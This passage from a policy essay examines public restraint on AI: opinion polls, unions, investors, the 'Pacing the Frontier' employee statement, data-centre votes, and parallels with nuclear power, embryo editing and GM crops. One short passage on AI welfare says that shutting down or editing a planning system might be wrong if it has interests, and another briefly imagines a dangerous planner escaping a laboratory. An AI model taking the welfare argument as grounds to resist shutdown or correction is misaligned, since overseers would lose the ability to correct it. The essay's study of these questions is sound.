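Earlier polls with different wording also found large majorities for caution. In a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, about eight in ten chose careful development to manage risks rather than rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 people, commissioned by a think tank that favours caution, 72 per cent preferred slowing AI down and 8 per cent preferred speeding it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

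Few people want to stop AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026, in which most respondents wanted AI to slow down but also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A politician can therefore claim public support for slowing AI down or for trying to outpace China.

All these polls asked about AI in general, so people may have answered with chatbots or deepfakes in mind. The most relevant result for agents is that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

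Meanwhile, people have been using AI more. In 2023, 21 per cent of American workers told the pollster Gallup that they used it at least occasionally in their jobs, according to *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed* (The Independent). *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* (TechRadar, 2026) reports that half of the 23,717 employees surveyed did in February 2026. By the second quarter the figure was 52 per cent, including 15 per cent who used it daily, according to *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (Semafor, 2026). Workers also grew more anxious over the same period. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent worried that technology could make their job obsolete, 7 percentage points more than a year earlier.

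These answers are consistent, because a worker who wants every developer to slow down gains nothing by being the only person in the office without AI, just as a side in Grace's game gains little by holding back alone. Some workers may also have little choice, since 47 per cent told Gallup that their organisation had adopted AI. High use is therefore weak evidence that people approve of AI, but it shows that their disapproval has not cost developers many sales.

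### Customers, unions and investors

A boycott can fail even if many customers are angry. Suppose an insurer earns $100 a year from each customer, and an agent that handles claims would raise this to $120. The insurer would still earn more with the agent unless more than a sixth of its customers left. If 64 per cent of customers disliked the agent, about a quarter of that group would have to leave to cancel the gain. They would also have to know that the insurer was using an agent, and find a rival that wasn't.

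Unions can restrain a technology more effectively because a contract binds the employer. In 2023, after a strike of almost five months, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which film studios cannot require writers to use AI or treat its output as a writer's work. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees, so the contract governs who decides to use it and who gets the credit, but does not keep it out of scripts.

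The writers could stop production by refusing to work. That threat weakens once an agent can do the strikers' jobs, so a union has the most power before then. Other unions have turned to politics. The service workers' union SEIU was among more than 130 groups that opposed a federal bill to block state AI laws, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

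Investors who sell their shares for ethical reasons usually sell them to people with fewer objections. Refusing to invest can hurt a company that needs new money, as AI developers do, but only if enough investors refuse. Investors may worry more about political risk than about their own ethical objections. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says that votes against data centres in November 2026 rattled investors.

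### What employees asked for

Employees have more leverage than most customers because few people can train a leading model. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google let its contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other contractors continued the work, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

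Resignations also have a limited effect on deployment. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI lost a critic and a skilled researcher but kept releasing models.

In 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

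The largest protest by AI developers' staff that year was milder. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that 1,134 employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It did not yet ask anyone to slow down. A copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of the signatures were anonymous.

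Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes a count in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, and they would be the hardest to replace if they refused to work.

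Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, thought the statement understated the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. thezvi replied that the wording had to be vague to attract so many signatures. That was a large concession, because signing committed nobody to stop work under any conditions. A promise to stop under certain conditions would have been a better test of what employees would give up.

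The statement's effect is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had acknowledged a week earlier. OpenAI paused some training, but Altman attributed this to the break-in, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported two days after the statement. By 4 August, more than 1,300 people had signed the statement and a Democratic congressman had endorsed it (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). As of early December, no government is known to have set up the effort the employees requested. The statement may still have made it easier for executives to discuss a slowdown in public, since Amodei published his first essay on pacing about six weeks later.

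Less visible refusals to build a system could matter more than public ones. A team may abandon a system on ethical grounds before anyone outside has heard of it, and Chappidi and Singh (2026) observe in *To Build or Not to Build?* that outsiders know little about such decisions. Counting the agents on sale therefore tends to understate how often objections succeed.

### Voters and data centres

Voters have had the clearest effect so far, but on data centres rather than on AI agents. In the November 2026 elections, Americans approved 44 local measures restricting data centres, according to one count in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The measures ranged from outright bans to advisory votes. The industry's only known win was in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents.

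In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. As Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 76 per cent would oppose a new one in their community. Many were worried about electricity bills, so their votes did not reflect only their views on AI. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who thought AI would do more harm than good were more opposed to local data centres.

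Public pressure affected politicians even before the election. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, but that year he announced a halt to new data centre permits. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a moratorium. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, so a real moratorium there could affect the whole industry.

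Even so, blocking projects might not delay AI by much. Suppose computing capacity would otherwise double every year, and half the blocked projects moved to other states, leaving the country with an eighth less capacity than planned. Capacity would then reach any given level about 2.3 months late. If none of the projects moved, the delay would be about five months. Developers could also shorten the delay by building abroad or using more of their existing computers for their most advanced models.

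Voters may find it harder to get a national law. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in preparation, would reportedly require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The bill would cover internal use, but requiring disclosure is much weaker than the slowdown most people tell pollsters they want.

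National politicians may also override local objections. Soon after the election, the Senate prepared to debate a bill to speed up building permits. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) opposed the bill, partly because the group expected it to help companies build gas-powered data centres against the wishes of local communities.

### Ethical objections

Some people object to letting machines make grave decisions, such as whom to kill, imprison or dismiss. Some think machines make too many mistakes, an objection that weakens as machines improve. Others think a person facing such a decision is owed a judgement by someone who can understand what is at stake and answer for the result. They would object to a machine passing sentence even if it made fewer mistakes than a human judge.

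Critics reply that human judges can be tired, prejudiced or careless, and that a defendant might prefer an accurate machine. The two sides disagree about whether only bad outcomes are wrong or whether the way someone reaches a decision can also be wrong. The objection to how decisions are made can restrain deployment for longer because no technical advance can resolve it. Both positions are compatible with California's ban on firing decisions made by AI alone and with the limit on full autonomy that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

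The objection about lost work concerns who bears the losses when agents replace workers. For example, an employer might replace a worker paid $60,000 a year with an agent that costs $40,000, saving $20,000. If the worker finds another job at $45,000, the worker loses $15,000 a year, but society gains $5,000. If the new job pays only $35,000, society loses $5,000 a year, and the employer still saves $20,000. The worker's loss is an externality, meaning the employer doesn't bear it, so the employer has the same incentive to deploy the agent in both cases.

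Economists often answer that the winners could compensate the losers whenever the total gain is positive. This is a good argument for a tax that funds payments to displaced workers, but it doesn't help those workers if nobody pays them. Keeping every existing job would also make customers pay more for services that an agent could provide cheaply.

A less familiar objection is that deployment might wrong the AI system itself. Carlsmith writes that sufficiently sophisticated systems might deserve moral concern, and that this possibility calls for "grave ethical caution" in many kinds of AI development. Planning and strategic awareness could give a system a stronger claim to moral status than a weather model has, if having aims that others can frustrate is enough. But if moral status requires the ability to feel pleasure or pain, planning alone would not establish it, because a system might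 pursue a goal without feeling anything when it fails.

If a company ran a million copies of a system that could suffer, it might harm a million beings, while its customers would see only a cheap service. Concern for the system's welfare also conflicts with some safety measures. Shutting down a planner, editing its aims or deceiving it in tests protects people, but might be wrong if the planner has interests of its own. Not building such a system would avoid this conflict.

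Concern for the possible welfare of AI systems has changed products, but there is no well-known case so far of a company withholding a profitable agent for the agent's sake. In 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models have a welfare of their own.

### Nuclear power, edited embryos and modified crops

People have resisted profitable technologies before. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, his colleague at the research group AI Impacts. The studies cover nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists human genetic engineering and genetically modified crops as plausible cases that the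 group has not investigated.

Resistance to nuclear power in the United States began with local protesters, who stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s. Regulators then tightened safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Of the reactors begun after 1978, the first to be completed were two in Georgia, where work started in 2013.

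AI Impacts estimates that generating a fifth of American electricity with cheaper nuclear power instead of coal would directly save $16 billion and prevent about 20,000 early deaths from air pollution each year. The direct saving almost disappears if nuclear power replaces natural gas instead. It also depends on how much cheaper reactors would be under different rules, which experts dispute.

Countries varied widely in how much they restrained nuclear power. Italy voted against it after the Chernobyl accident and closed its plants by 1990. In 2011, 94 per cent of Italian voters rejected a plan to return to it. Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident that year and finished in 2023. France produced about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power when AI Impacts compared these countries. The French government had announced its nuclear expansion without a public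 or parliamentary debate, and later protests did not reverse it.

Scientists led the resistance to human germline editing, which makes heritable changes to an embryo's genes. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Dozens of countries prohibit clinical use. Restraint failed in China in 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. Colleagues condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

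The restraint on editing embryos has held almost everywhere for about a decade, but it has not yet required much sacrifice. Most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can have a clinic select an unaffected embryo, so few need editing. The temptation to edit would be much stronger if editing could safely make children healthier than embryo selection can.

European shoppers and environmental groups led the resistance to GM crops. Supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own brands in the late 1990s, and the European Union approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation, and more than half have done so. Farmers gave up the possible savings from buying less pesticide and losing less of their harvest. Europe also lost research. The German company BASF, for example, moved its plant-science headquarters to the United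 States in 2012.

Restraint on GM crops in Europe has lasted more than 25 years, with large exceptions. Spain kept growing an insect-resistant GM maize, and farmers across Europe feed their animals imported GM soya. Disapproval was strong only where people could see the technology. Shoppers can avoid GM food because it carries a label, but meat and milk from animals raised on GM feed don't need one.

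### How far the comparison holds

Planning systems resemble these technologies in some respects and differ in others that matter for restraint:

| | What outsiders can see | What one more requires | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant | The whole plant | Billions of dollars and years of building | Electricity users and people who breathe cleaner air |
| Edited embryo | Little, unless someone talks | A skilled clinic and willing parents | The family |
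| GM crop | Labelled food, but not its use as feed | Seed | Farmers and seed companies |
| Another copy of an agent | Often nothing | Computing time | The developer and its customer |
| A new leading model | The data centre, but not its purpose | A large data centre and rare skills | The developer |

An agent that sorts invoices in a back office resembles GM animal feed in that customers don't see it, it saves the business money, and rivals soon copy it. Public disapproval is unlikely to stop such deployments unless a law requires disclosure or bans them. An agent that phones people or fires them is easier to notice and therefore easier to resist.

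Training a leading model is like building a nuclear plant in that it needs a large site and only a few companies can do it. Local protesters can block the site, and a national government could regulate the companies. But Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may look like one updating a search engine. To tell them apart, an inspector would need access to the computers as well as the building.

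Protests against AI products may also slow AI's development less than protests against nuclear plants slowed nuclear power. Engineers normally learn to build things more cheaply by building more of them, so blocking nuclear plants also prevented cost reductions. AI developers, however, can learn from using their agents internally. If the public refused to buy agents, developers would lose revenue for training the next model, but they could still use agents to help build it.

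Korzekwa's biggest doubt about the historical comparison is whether anyone could have captured the value that society gave up. Much of nuclear power's benefit was cleaner air, which a power company cannot sell. AI developers can charge directly for an agent's work, so they have a stronger reason to fight restrictions and more money to fight them with. The fact that some countries gave up nuclear power therefore doesn't prove that a country would give up planning systems.

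Partial restraint may also achieve less with AI than with nuclear power. A country with half as many nuclear plants has roughly half the risk of an accident. But if one sufficiently capable planner could cause a global disaster, restraint in most countries would leave much of the danger in place. Germany could reduce its accident risk by closing its own reactors, whatever France did, but banning such planners at home would not protect it from one that escaped from a French laboratory.

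A disaster could strengthen opposition, as Fukushima did in Germany, though the public's response might be hard to predict. Korzekwa observes that many people took Chernobyl as a reason to abolish nuclear power when it was also a reason to design reactors better. If an AI agent fails seriously, voters might similarly ban a useful product and leave the developer's internal systems unregulated.

Long-standing restraint can weaken when a new buyer appears. The AI Now Institute argues in *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* that the current revival of nuclear power almost exclusively serves AI's demand for electricity, and that governments are using competition with China to justify weaker safety standards. The institute campaigns against this expansion, so its account is not neutral.
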